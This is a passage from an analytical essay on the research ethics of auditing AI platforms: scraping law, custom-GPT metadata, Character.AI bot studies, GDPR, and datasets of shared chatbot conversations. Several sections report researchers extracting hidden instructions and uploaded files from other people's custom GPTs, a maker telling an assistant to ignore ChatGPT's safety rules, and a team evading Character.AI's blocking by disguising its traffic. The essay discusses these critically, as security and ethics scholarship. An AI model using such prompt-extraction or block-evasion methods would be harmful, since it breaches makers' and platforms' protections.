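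American courts consider whether access to a page is technically restricted more than whose interests the restriction protects. As Brown and colleagues explain, courts have found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, does not apply to scraping pages that are open to the general public. It can apply to password-protected pages, although courts have accepted a valid user account as authorization. A company can withdraw that authorization by closing the account, blocking the user's IP address or sending a letter, and continued access may then break the law. An auditor could therefore face legal risk for bypassing a barrier that protects no one, but could lawfully read something its author meant only for a few friends.

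### Keller's hard cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give qualified researchers access to data that is "publicly accessible" in their interfaces, but it does not define the phrase. Keller wants regulators to read it broadly, to cover whatever platforms display to the public. She would rely on a separate rule in the act to protect people, which lets researchers use data only in ways that are necessary for their purpose and proportionate to it. For example, researchers studying health care fraud could collect posts from a Facebook group for cancer patients but discard identifying details and irrelevant posts.

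Keller tests the proposal on cases where "publicly accessible" could reasonably mean different things. In 2023, X temporarily hid all posts from visitors who had not logged in, although anyone could still open an account and read them. Users had meant many of these posts for anyone to read, and Keller argues that a platform should not be able to withdraw such posts from research on its own. She accepts that a login might count for more on a service whose users had good reason to think it kept the general public out.

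The largest "private" Facebook groups have millions of members. An introductory passage of the act treats material as disseminated to the public if the platform admits members without a human decision. Keller finds this relevant but not conclusive, because the passage explains a different term that lawmakers used for other purposes. The test can also mislead in practice, because an administrator who approves every applicant makes a human decision each time but keeps nobody out.

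Deleted posts raise different issues depending on who deleted them. Researchers who study content moderation need to see what platforms removed, so excluding those posts would defeat much of the research. Keller thinks researchers may often keep them, though they will probably have to report and delete child sexual abuse material. Users who delete their own posts expect them to disappear and often have a legal right to that. But politicians and influencers delete posts too, sometimes to hide something important. Keller would require researchers to plan how they will respect users' deletions, rather than automatically exclude these posts.

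Posts with few viewers are the most common problem. Keller cites early research in which 48 percent of Twitter users had fewer than ten followers. A law could set a cutoff based on views or followers, but she notes that researchers who try to avoid collecting such posts often fail for technical reasons. She prefers to limit what researchers do with the posts after collecting them.

### The case for a narrow definition

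Keller acknowledges that reasonable people may disagree and that courts might exclude some kinds of data altogether. One reason to exclude them is that her approach relies on researchers' judgment after they have collected the data. Kaufman's team removed names and consulted an ethics board, but its safeguards still failed within days. A rule against collecting profiles that were closed to outsiders would have protected those students regardless of how the team handled the data.

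A fixed rule is also easier for the people who post. They can learn that a members-only group is off limits to researchers and decide what to write there, whereas they cannot predict how someone will weigh their interests in a project they have never heard of.

Keller's approach also depends on European law, which she contrasts with law in the United States, where information that becomes "public" may automatically lose many legal protections. If American researchers adopted her broad definition without the duty of proportionate use, they would be repeating the OkCupid researcher's excuse that the data was already public.

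A narrow definition of "public" would make it easy for companies to escape scrutiny by putting a login in front of anything embarrassing. It could also help people who spread abuse or fraud, since they would have good reason to mark their posts as off limits.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) suggests a way to grade public data. It defines public platform data as whatever anyone can access, then singles out "high-influence" data, which matters most to civic life because of factors such as its reach and source. *Better Access* presents this framework as the minimum that platforms should provide, so it does not rule out research on other public data. But reach is a useful guide to how much protection a post deserves. A politician whose post reached a million people has a much weaker claim to be left alone than a parent whose video reached a few dozen.

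Keller's reading works better for barriers that companies impose, because a company should not decide by itself what the public may learn about it. The narrow reading works better when a person has chosen the audience, because that choice is good evidence of what the person wanted.

### The Character.AI study

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied what kinds of characters people create on Character.AI. They collected the text that creators use to define their bots, such as names, greetings and backstories, but not conversations. Between April and August 2025 they gathered 5,761,412 of these descriptions by 337,863 creators, and they analyzed 2,468 closely.

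Creators can make a bot private, unlisted or public. The team collected only bots that a visitor could open without an account, which included public and unlisted ones. It quoted only public bots and removed the unlisted ones from the dataset it plans to share with other researchers on request. The ethics board at New York University judged the study exempt from full review.

These rules treat reading, quoting and sharing as separate acts, as Keller's approach recommends. They also give some weight to the creator's choice. The team found 2,889 unlisted bots through the site map, a list of addresses that Character.AI had published and has since discontinued. So the company had made the bots easy to find, although their creators' settings kept them out of search. Some creators may have changed the setting after the company compiled the list. Under a strict, narrow definition of public, the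 team would have discarded these bots as soon as it saw the setting. The study would have lost very little data, because the bots made up about 0.4 percent of the profile pages the team collected at that stage.

Bots are public by default, so a bot may be public only because its creator never thought about visibility. The public label is therefore weaker evidence of what creators wanted than the unlisted label, which they probably chose. The creators may also be young. Character.AI accepted American users from the age of 13 when the team collected the data, and the researchers think its users were probably relatively young.

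Some of the quoted descriptions belong to bots with almost no audience. Kieserman and colleagues quote one from a bot with no upvotes and 21 interactions, the total number of messages exchanged with it, most of which the creator may have sent. The team reworded its Reddit quotations so that nobody could trace them through a search, but quoted the Character.AI descriptions word for word, along with the bots' popularity figures. The risk to creators is probably small, since the descriptions are mostly fiction and the paper does not attach usernames to them. But many concern romance, sex or violence, and a creator might not want classmates to find out who wrote them. Rewording the descriptions of little-used bots would have weakened the study very little.

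During the collection, Character.AI began to block the team's requests. The researchers continued by making their traffic look more like an ordinary visitor's. They describe this in a technical appendix, but in the ethics section they say only that they took care not to disrupt the site. Every page they read was still open to any visitor, so the block did not protect anything creators had kept private. It may have protected the company's servers or its commercial data, and the researchers do not discuss which. Ogundoyin's team and the researchers who studied Reddit's AI search would have counted a technical block as a reason to stop. Kieserman and colleagues counted a page as public if a visitor could see it without an account, and under that rule it stays public even after the company tries to block the researcher.

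## Public metadata, and the people it describes

Researchers can gather far more of the information a service gives every visitor than any visitor would. Shen, Shen and colleagues did this in the GPT Store with a program they describe in *GPTRACKER*. The store's front page shows only about 200 assistants, so the program searches for the 10,000 most common English words, the same method that supplied the listings for *When GPT Spills the Tea*. The program began in March 2024 and repeated the searches every two weeks. By the sixteenth round, in October, the total had grown from 511,479 assistants to 755,297.

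The program saves four kinds of metadata:

- **The assistant:** its ID, name, description, category, suggested opening questions, dates of creation and last update, and number of conversations
- **The maker:** an ID, a display name, a website if the maker has linked one, and whether the maker has linked a LinkedIn, GitHub or X account
- **Users' opinions:** the average rating and the number of ratings
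- **The setup:** the tools the assistant uses, the full configuration of any outside service it connects to, and the IDs and types of files the maker has uploaded

An ethics board approved the study, and the team wrote a data management plan with its institute's data protection staff. Only authorized researchers can open the server that holds the data, and the team anonymizes personal details before storing them. For social media accounts, it stores only whether one is linked.

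This restraint limited the study only slightly. The team could still report that 7.8 percent of makers whose assistants broke OpenAI's rules had linked a LinkedIn account, compared with 5.5 percent of other makers. It gave up following individual makers across social networks, citing ethical reasons.

Makers' websites got less protection, although a personal website can identify its owner at least as easily as an X account. The team extracted 26,275 web domains from the metadata and checked them for phishing and malware, which required the domains themselves rather than a true-or-false field.

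Repeating the searches also reveals what a single visit would not, as in Nissenbaum's shopping-cart example. By comparing rounds, Shen and colleagues found five makers who built a similar assistant after their first one disappeared, including one whose main change was removing the word "jailbroken" from the name. When an assistant drops out of the search results, the program checks its page to see whether it still exists. A maker who regrets a listing can hide it from the public, but the researchers already have a copy and know roughly when it disappeared.

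### What researchers can learn without asking a question

A custom GPT can use what OpenAI calls an Action to pass information from a chat to an outside service, such as a flight search or an advertising network. The maker must link to a privacy policy and specify what information the Action may request. These specifications are part of the metadata, so researchers don't have to read anyone's conversations to study what assistants are set up to collect.

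In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) gathered 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 Actions they contained. GPT-4o sorted the descriptions of requested data into 145 types, such as email addresses and passwords. Three people checked a random sample of 2,013 descriptions and found that the model had chosen the right type for about 92 percent of them.

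One-fifth of the Actions requested ten or more items. Among assistants with Actions, 9.1 percent requested security credentials, which OpenAI forbids. Most of these credentials were keys for other software services, and only 0.7 percent of assistants with Actions requested passwords. Fewer than one in twenty assistants had an Action, so those requesting credentials made up about 0.4 percent of all assistants in the study.

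The team then used a language model to compare each Action's requests with its privacy policy, and found the two consistent for only 5.8 percent of Actions. When people checked a sample of the model's judgments, about one in seven of the reported mismatches was wrong, so the true share of consistent Actions is probably somewhat higher.

*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,286 custom GPTs, the ones out of 343,122 whose Actions the researchers could analyze consistently. Those Actions had 44,102 parameters, the named slots that an Action fills with information from the chat. The researchers labeled 775 parameters by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labeled the rest. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.87 on hand-labeled examples it had not trained on.

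About 35 percent of the parameters, 15,392 in all, fell into categories that the researchers call sensitive or identifying. A third of those hold web addresses or language settings, which often reveal little about a person, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. Another third are much more concerning because they may hold the user's whole message or conversation.

The privacy policies fully disclosed the personal data that 15 percent of the assistants could send, and some of it for another 43 percent. For 38 percent, the policy was missing or inaccessible, or did not mention the relevant data. The 15 percent figure overstates disclosure. The paper's breakdown by type of data implies that at most 42 of the 792 assistants in that 15 percent requested any personal data, so the rest had nothing to disclose.

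These specifications show what an assistant may send, which can differ from what it does send. To check, Carrillo and colleagues set up three small services that copied Actions from their dataset, then typed in their own test messages and watched what arrived. One maker had asked in its specification for the user's original request with any names blanked out. The researchers report that ChatGPT instead passes on the full conversation.

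Wu and colleagues tested a recipe assistant that carried advertising. They told it what food they had at home and that a doctor had found high blood sugar. The recipe service received a short list of ingredients and the words "low carb", while the advertising service also received the remark about blood sugar.

Users would struggle to discover any of this for themselves, and the researchers found it without using any real user's data. They also used metadata to choose which assistants to test, so they needed only a few invented messages. This is the strongest argument for leaving auditors free to read public metadata.

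### When a listing is about a person

Metadata about a product often describes its maker too. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, examined 1,863 makers on an independent website that lists custom GPTs. The site identified 439 of them by a web domain, 12 by an X handle, and the rest by a name or other text. The researchers justify their data sources by saying that collection complied with each site's robots.txt file, but the makers had no part in writing those files.

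Many makers would not mind having their public metadata studied. They had submitted their assistants to the site, presumably to attract users, and a business that lists its web address wants strangers to read it. Someone who builds a chatbot for fun and shares it with a few friends may feel differently, even if anyone can open its page.

Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, took account of this difference. Their program started with users whose characters appeared on the site's front page, moved on to the people those users followed, and continued in the same way for six months. It collected data on about 1.3 million users and 3 million characters. Half the users had four or fewer followers, and half the characters had 373 or fewer interactions.

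Lee and Joseph treated any character with fewer than 50,000 interactions as "semi-private" and did not quote it. Kieserman and colleagues printed the description of a bot with 21 interactions, which that rule would have prohibited. The cutoff is arbitrary, and a character with 40,000 interactions is hardly private. But the rule did little to limit the study, since tens of thousands of popular characters remained available as examples.

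The rule covers only what the researchers quote. Their program still copied users' display names, short biographies and lists of the people they followed, which it needed to find more users. The biographies are harder to justify, because the researchers analyze characters' greetings and say themselves that information about specific users would not help present the results. They do not publish data on individual users, but they offer their dataset to other academics on request.

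A popularity cutoff also does not protect the people whom characters imitate. Lee and Joseph count 2.2 billion interactions with characters based on real people, such as K-pop singers, athletes and YouTubers. A large audience suggests that the maker wanted strangers to use the character, but it is not evidence of what the imitated person wanted. A researcher who quotes such a character may also spread an invented story about that person.

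### Data that a page sends but does not show

Much of what the two data-flow studies analyzed never appears on an assistant's page. According to Shen and colleagues, the page shows whether an assistant uses an outside service, but the data behind the page contains the service's full configuration. That data also includes the IDs and types of uploaded files.

*When GPT Spills the Tea*, by the same team, calls the exposure of the file data a design flaw, because the page doesn't need that data. The flaw affected the 154,870 assistants in the study that had files, nearly a quarter of the total.

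Such data is public in the sense that any visitor's browser receives it, so an auditor who reads it bypasses no barrier. But makers cannot tell from the page that the data is there, so leaving a listing up is not evidence that they agreed to share it. OpenAI may not have meant to share it either.

Auditors therefore need a reason to use each field. The configuration of outside services is a good one to use because it shows where users' information may go and usually reveals little about the maker's private life. File IDs are less useful for most audits. They are usually harmless, but *When GPT Spills the Tea* notes that they could help someone identify patients if a maker had uploaded medical records. A team that wants to know how many assistants have files can count the IDs and then delete them.

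Auditors can also find it hard to describe how they obtained this data. Wu and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they did not try to reverse engineer OpenAI's store, because OpenAI offers no API for collecting its listings. They took the assistants' IDs from other websites instead, then used them to request each assistant's full specification from an internal address on OpenAI's servers. This was a modest step, since the servers supplied the data for public assistants and returned an error for the rest. Even so, someone who read only the ethics statement might think the team had barely accessed OpenAI's systems.

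Tricking an assistant into revealing its maker's hidden instructions or files bypasses a restriction, which reading the public metadata does not. OpenAI leaves the metadata's instructions field empty unless the maker requests it, and it meant to let only makers download the files they had uploaded. A file may also contain information about people who have never heard of the assistant, and an auditor cannot know what is in it before opening it.

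*When GPT Spills the Tea* extracted files to show that OpenAI's protection failed. The team reviewed 566 of the extracted PDFs and judged that 163 infringed copyright. Some makers had tried to prevent extraction by telling their assistants never to reveal uploaded material. The team had an ethics board's approval, kept the files from outsiders and reported the flaw to OpenAI.

Security research can justify such a step, but only within limits. The researchers could have proved that the flaw existed by attacking assistants they had built themselves. They needed other people's assistants to find out how common it was. They needed to open the files only to learn what was in them, which is the weakest of the three reasons for reading a stranger's documents.

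Shen and colleagues also extracted the hidden instructions of one assistant that offered to explain how to cross borders without legal permission. They found that its maker had told it to ignore ChatGPT's safety rules. The public interest in that finding is fairly strong, but the team could not have learned this from public metadata alone.

### Public data under the GDPR

In the European Union, personal data remains legally protected after it becomes public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a maker's name, personal website or account ID, but generally not the name of a large company. The regulation can also apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor the behavior of people in the EU.

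The GDPR allows studies like GPTracker but imposes duties on the people who run them. They need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or, often for universities, a task in the public interest. They may collect only what their purpose requires, a principle called data minimization. People also have a right to know that researchers are using their data. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, researchers may be excused from doing so, but they should publish the information instead.

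Recording only whether a maker has a social media account, as true or false, is a good example of data minimization. Replacing a maker's name with a code protects the maker less, because the data remains personal as long as the researchers can link the code to the maker.

Stricter rules cover sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. One exception allows the use of data that a person has "manifestly" made public, though the other duties still apply. This exception is narrow. Lee and Joseph found that some Character.AI users write characters that explore gender expression. A researcher might guess something about a user from such a character, but the user has not announced it.

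The regulation also requires personal data to be accurate, so if a study mistakenly labels an identifiable maker's product as fraudulent or illegal, the label may be unlawful as well as unfair.

### Naming makers and releasing datasets

Researchers who find a dangerous assistant have a reason to name it, since people may be using it. Naming it also makes the researchers' findings easier for readers to check. But it exposes the maker, who may have meant no harm, to anger and ridicule.

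Wu and colleagues found signs that many makers are amateurs. Nearly 2 percent of the assistants with Actions contained an unneeded sample Action that OpenAI's editing tool had once offered. The researchers suspect that many makers add these samples by accident. The maker who expected ChatGPT to blank out names may have been trying to protect users. For mistakes like these, contacting the maker privately is a better first step than publishing their name.

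As a compromise, Shen and colleagues usually give only the first two words of an assistant's name and the first four characters of its maker's ID. But they print some of the suspicious web addresses in full, including one that appears to contain a person's name. OpenAI requires makers to prove that they control any domain they link, so anyone who looks up a printed address may find the person the shortened ID was supposed to protect.

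The team had some reason to print the addresses, since they could warn potential victims. But security scanners make mistakes, and they can flag a site because someone hacked it, which makes its owner a victim too. The results also depend on how many scanners must agree. Shen and colleagues called a domain malicious only if at least four security companies did, and found 50 such domains among 26,275. Zhao and colleagues counted any domain that at least one scanner called malicious or suspicious, and flagged 89 of 439. The threshold does not explain the whole gap, because the two studies looked at different groups of makers, but a single scanner's warning is still too weak a basis for naming anyone.

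Releasing a dataset raises similar problems on a larger scale, but it also lets other researchers reuse the data and check the results. Zhao and colleagues and Carrillo and colleagues both used BeeTrove, an existing collection of about 334,000 listings, so they didn't have to repeat most of the crawl. The journal that published the 2026 data-flow study marks the study's research materials as available and its results as reproduced. Carrillo and colleagues could hardly have met that standard if they had kept everything private.

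A public dataset preserves listings after their makers have deleted them. While the listings are still online, removing makers' names from the dataset offers little protection, because anyone can search for an assistant's description and find its maker. Zimmer identified Harvard as the source of an anonymized Facebook dataset from much less information.

A sensible compromise is to publish the data about products and share the data about makers only with researchers who apply for it. The specifications that Wu and colleagues studied would lose little value without the makers' names. Random codes could replace the names, so that researchers could still tell makers apart when studying those who repeatedly break the rules.

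### What auditors owe to makers they report

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the company before they publish, so it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. *When GPT Spills the Tea* followed this practice. Reporting a list of rule-breaking assistants is different because the company can respond by removing other people's work.

Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 assistants to OpenAI on September 11, 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73 percent) were gone. The team inferred that OpenAI had removed an assistant if its page no longer worked, so the count may include a few that their makers deleted or hid. But removals jumped in this round and were steady in the others, so OpenAI very likely acted on the list. Rodriguez and colleagues' report led to far fewer removals.

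In November the team reported another 247 assistants, which brought the total to 2,051. The paper says OpenAI took down "thousands" of assistants, but it counts only 1,316 removals.

The list was compiled in two steps. A smaller version of GPT-4o first used each assistant's name, description and suggested questions to score the risk that it broke OpenAI's rules on subjects such as fraud, malware and hate speech. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 assistants with high scores and kept only those that both considered violations, which removed about a third.

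The team examined 120 of the model's false alarms. In 63 cases the listing showed no sign of misuse; one of these assistants was called "Code Generator". Another 26 assistants were meant to prevent misuse, for example by detecting scams, and 22 involved games, fiction or role-play. If the team had sent OpenAI the model's classifications unchecked, hundreds of makers could have lost assistants that broke no rule.

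Human review can still leave mistakes. The two researchers disagreed about some assistants with alarming names and harmless content, such as one called "Poison Maker", and about others named after criminals. The team left these out, which was fair. But two reviewers can agree and still be wrong, especially when they judge a product by its listing. When the team tested assistants flagged for hate speech, the assistants answered fewer than half of their own suggested questions. An assistant that advertises something it won't do may still break OpenAI's rules, but it is less dangerous than its listing suggests.

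Nobody knows how many of the 1,804 reports were mistaken, but an error rate of only 2 percent would mean that about 36 assistants were wrongly reported. A hobbyist whose assistant has ten users may find losing it a small annoyance. The most popular assistant on the team's list had about 300,000 conversations, and the maker of a product like that could lose income and reputation.

A maker whose assistant is removed after a mistaken report should be able to find out why, contest the report and have the assistant restored. Wu and colleagues came closest to providing this, because they notified the affected developers as well as OpenAI. Shen and colleagues describe reporting only to OpenAI. They would have struggled to contact most makers, partly because they had chosen not to store social media accounts. Warning every maker in advance would also have been unwise, since people running phishing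 sites could have used the time to move them.

OpenAI can reach every maker through their account, and it decides what to remove, so it should bear most of the duty to notify makers and hear appeals. The auditors should help OpenAI decide fairly, which they can do by sending the evidence for each assistant, separating clear cases of fraud from doubtful ones, and asking OpenAI to review each case before it acts. If a maker later shows that a report was wrong, the auditors should tell OpenAI and correct their dataset, including any copies shared with other researchers.

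## Why other people's conversations are left alone

Auditors do not collect, read or publish other people's chats unless those people have agreed, because people rarely write to a chatbot for strangers to read. The rule for listing metadata is less strict because makers publish listings so that strangers will find their assistants.

One reason for the rule is that chats can contain sensitive personal information. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Of these, 47 percent had used it for health or wellness advice, 35 percent had discussed personal finances and 27 percent had sought mental health support. Details also accumulate over a long chat, so someone who mentions a city, an employer and a rare disease may be easy to identify without giving a name.

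Chats also describe people who take no part in them. A user who asks how to handle a divorce or a difficult employee is telling the chatbot about a spouse or a colleague. That person probably doesn't know the conversation exists, and so can't object if a researcher reads it.

Chatbot users write for a machine, or sometimes for a friend they later send the transcript to, and may admit things they would leave out of a forum post. Under contextual integrity, a researcher is a new recipient, so a user's willingness to tell the chatbot something does not settle whether the researcher may read it.

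Most audits lose little by following the rule, because they can use invented questions.

### What ChatGPT users think of sharing

Tran and colleagues asked respondents to rate the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information. Eighty-two percent called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Overall, respondents rated chats as more sensitive than emails and social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

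The main part of the survey was an experiment. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone had received their ChatGPT conversations. Every scenario combined seven details chosen at random:

- who received the chats
- which country the recipient was in
- what the recipient wanted them for
- which chats they were, such as those about health or work
- whether anyone had asked the user's consent, merely informed the user, or done neither
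- whether the chats were anonymous
- whether they still contained identifying information

Respondents then rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

On average, respondents rated the appropriateness of sharing their chats at 37.6 out of 100. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a significant difference. This held whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurance company, a charity or a university researcher. Respondents found it no more acceptable to share their chats for a public research dataset, or for a study of AI's risks to society, than for personalized advertising.

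Procedure mattered more. Telling the user nothing lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving identifying information in the chats lowered it by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymize them lowered it by 1.4. Users who were only informed gave almost the same ratings as users who were asked for consent, although Tran and colleagues emphasize informed consent.

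These effects are small. The statistical model predicts a rating of about 41 for a typical scenario with every safeguard in place, and about 34 with none. The safeguards made sharing less objectionable, but not acceptable to the average respondent. Individual ratings varied widely, so some people were comfortable with sharing. Respondents were fairly willing (63 out of 100) to let a chatbot use their past chats to personalize its answers, which suggests that they object less when the chats stay with the product they wrote to.

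The lack of any difference between recipients is harder to interpret. Surprisingly, Americans were no more troubled by a recipient in China than by one at home, but some respondents may have stopped noticing the details after thirty similar paragraphs. The published results also give identical figures for two of the recipients and two of the locations, so one set is probably a copying error. The survey gives researchers no reason to assume a good cause makes their access welcome, but it is only weak evidence that people don't care who reads their chats. It also asked about chat histories in general, while the hardest cases involve chats that users chose to share with somebody.

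### How shared chats reached Google

ChatGPT's share button creates a web page with a copy of the conversation, at an address too long to guess. Anyone with the address can open the page. In the summer of 2025, the window that confirmed the new link contained an unticked box labeled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller text underneath that read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". A chat was supposed to appear in Google only if the user shared it and then ticked the box.

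Thousands of people shared ChatGPT conversations and made them discoverable by search engines. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that after Fast Company found these chats in search results, OpenAI at first defended the option's labeling as "sufficiently clear", then withdrew the option. *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (Malwarebytes, August 1, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the feature had created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident.

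Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, thinks it was reasonable for users to be confused by the option, though some commentators found it too plain to misunderstand. To make an informed choice, a user had to know that a link can be open to anyone and still hard to find, that search engines keep an index of pages, and that ChatGPT could control whether a chat was included in it. Many people click through such windows without reading them. Others may have read the text but not taken it literally, because hardly anyone who shares a chat would want it in Google.

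Some of these users probably did understand the option, but the news reports do not establish how many. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were told less. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, and that the share button carried no warning that this could happen. Forbes identified and contacted two of the users, and neither had known that their chats were public. Their identification also shows that a transcript can reveal who wrote it.

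Clear wording does not prevent every mistake. Meta labeled a button in its AI app "Post to feed" and explained that anyone would be able to see the conversation. Willison praises the wording but notes that people still posted humiliating secrets.

OpenAI asked search engines to remove the ChatGPT pages, but it could not take back copies others had already made. One researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 of the indexed conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that the dataset included discussions of confidential contracts, what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements, and people trying to make sense of their relationships. Many of the chats were harmless requests for LinkedIn posts.

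### Two academic collections

Academic teams also collected shared chats but handled them very differently. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) examines how much private information such chats expose. The team gathered links from search engines and web archives in August 2025 and analyzed 100,342 conversations from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

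The team kept what users had typed and discarded the chatbots' replies. Software first replaced recognizable items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, with coded placeholders. A language model running on the team's own computer then looked for private details in the remaining text and scored the risk they posed. It found some in 8,131 conversations, or 8 percent, with a share of 7 percent for ChatGPT and 37 percent for Copilot. About three-quarters of the individual disclosures were low-risk, such as a city mentioned without other identifying details. The model rated 247 critical, a category that covers working passwords and health details about an identifiable person.

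Three privacy experts checked the model on 200 conversations. It flagged location details, the largest category in the results, about twice as often as the experts did on average. The experts also found private details in 31 of the 117 sampled conversations that the model had marked as clean. The true share could therefore be well above 8 percent, although some of what the model found was trivial.

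In conversations so long that they had to be split into pieces for the model, 60 percent of the disclosures came in the final quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may relax as a chat goes on, or may need to give more specific details to solve their problem. A share link publishes the whole transcript, and someone who shares a long chat for one useful answer may not remember everything else in it.

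In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had the broader aim of building a collection that shows how people use different chatbots, with features that earlier datasets leave out, such as the sources a chatbot cites. They searched the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of saved web pages, for addresses in the format that each company uses for shared chats, and collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. An ethics board approved the collection, and the team removed identifying details and released the dataset publicly.

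### The defense of using shared chats

The ShareChat paper's ethics statement and the team's account of the dataset's uses suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Users shared the chats voluntarily.
2. The researchers bypassed no barrier to get them.
3. Removing identifying details protects the users.
4. The research is valuable enough to justify the risk that remains.

Every user pressed a share button, but they didn't all agree to the same thing. Someone who posts a ChatGPT link on Reddit wants strangers to open it, but someone who sent a Grok link to a friend in early 2025 had no warning that it might turn up in a search. ShareChat includes 14,415 Grok chats from December 2024 to October 2025, which covers that period. Collecting links from an archive makes it harder to tell what the user agreed to, because either the user or the friend may have posted the link. A ChatGPT link could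 also end up in the archive even if the user left the "discoverable" box unticked, since the box only applied to web searches.

Yan and colleagues undercut this premise when they explain the dataset's scientific merits. They criticize earlier collections because participants knew researchers would see their chats and may have behaved differently. ShareChat's users, they argue, behaved authentically because nobody was monitoring them. This is an advantage, but it exists only because these users did not expect researchers to read what they wrote. They chose to share their chats with someone, but that does not mean they agreed to be studied.

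The claim about barriers is accurate, since neither team needed a password. But an address that nobody can guess keeps strangers out until someone puts it on a list, and both teams worked from such lists. By the time Mollaeefar's team collected its data in August 2025, OpenAI had announced that it was removing chats from search results because people had shared them by accident. Some auditors stop when a company blocks their software, even if the block may only protect the company, and they have a stronger reason to stop when a company withdraws material to protect its users.

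The defense is weakest on de-identification. The ShareChat team used Microsoft's Presidio software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar items. They then used a language model to check about 1.3 million messages, and it flagged around 63,500 that might still contain personal information. The researchers examined 50 flagged entries, found that only 3.7 percent of the warnings were correct, and concluded that the redaction was highly effective.

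That check reveals little about what the audit missed, because the researchers looked only at entries it had flagged. Even at a 3.7 percent rate, more than 2,000 of the flagged messages would contain personal information. The team removed some messages over such concerns, but evidently not every flagged one, since the audit flagged 252 Claude messages and the team removed only 140 for any reason.

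Redaction software also works item by item, while people often identify themselves through a combination of facts. According to Mollaeefar and colleagues, later research found many private disclosures in WildChat, an earlier public dataset, even though its creators had also redacted it. Anyone who repeats the published collection method can match a redacted chat to its original, if the original is still online or in the archive. Yan and colleagues dropped conversations in languages that their software could not handle, but they say the original links to those chats, which lead to unredacted text, remain available to future researchers.

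The dataset's license forbids users from identifying anyone, which will restrain honest researchers but not a blackmailer. Withdrawing a dataset later may not help much. Tran and colleagues report that ShareGPT, an earlier collection of shared chats, was withdrawn because it contained Social Security numbers and other personal information, but the ShareChat paper still lists it among existing public datasets.

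The research does have value. Using the dataset, Yan and colleagues found that Grok cited posts on X more than three times as often as Wikipedia, and they compared how completely each chatbot dealt with its users' requests. Completeness is hard to study without real conversations, because invented requests are tidier than real ones. Citations are much easier to study without them, because researchers could ask Grok their own questions and count the sources, although their mix of questions would differ from that of ordinary users. They could also compare how quickly chatbots respond, as the paper does, with the same limitation.

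When a dataset serves many future projects, no one can weigh benefit against risk for each one, either. The users bear the risk as soon as the data is public, whatever anyone later does with it. If the team gave the full text only to researchers who applied for it, as Zheng and colleagues do with their YouTube sample, it would keep most of the scientific value and expose far fewer people to malicious readers.

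### Studying an exposure without adding to it

Mollaeefar and colleagues have a better justification than the ShareChat team, because they were studying the exposure itself. Their results could help people like those in the data, for example by persuading companies to scan a chat for private details before creating a link. They also acknowledge that the public backlash suggests users had not understood what sharing meant, so they treated the chats as highly confidential even though anyone could open them.

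This justifies some reading, but only as much as the research question requires. Researchers need to read people's chats to learn what they revealed, but not to learn how large an exposure is or how it happens. They can gauge its scale by counting the links in a search engine. To find out how it happens, they could write their own chats, share some with the box ticked and some without, and see which ones Google lists.

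Even then, software can do most of the reading. A program that counts phone numbers intrudes less than a person who reads about a stranger's marriage, provided the text stays on a secure computer and nobody looks at it later. Mollaeefar's team kept the data on isolated machines and read only the 200 conversations it needed to check the model. The team reports totals and promises to delete the conversations after publication.

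These precautions prevent other researchers from checking the results against the original data, as the team acknowledges. Some of them also achieve less than they seem to. The team withholds the details of its collection method so that criminals cannot copy it, but it names the sources and the address format for ChatGPT links, and the ShareChat paper describes the same approach openly. In the ethics section, the team promises not to publish any conversation content, even redacted, but elsewhere the paper refers to two examples "extracted from our dataset" in an appendix.

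The team had no direct contact with the people in its data. That protects their privacy, but someone whose working password is online would probably want to know. Researchers could warn these users without identifying them by sending the links with the most serious disclosures to OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which can reach users through their accounts and disable the pages. Researchers who claim that an exposure study serves users should take this step unless the links no longer work, as Mollaeefar and colleagues say is the case for theirs.

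So an exposure can justify a brief, mostly automated examination by people who then delete what they collected. It is a much weaker reason to build a permanent collection, and it is no reason to publish one, because publication would repeat the harm being studied.

### Researchers' own accounts

Auditors can often study what happens to private conversations by supplying the conversations themselves. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) tested whether chat sites pass users' words to advertising and analytics companies. The researchers created accounts on 42 sites, 25 of them general chatbots and 17 specialized in health, law or education. They typed in prepared messages, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighborhood, recorded everything the browser sent out, and searched that traffic for their own words.

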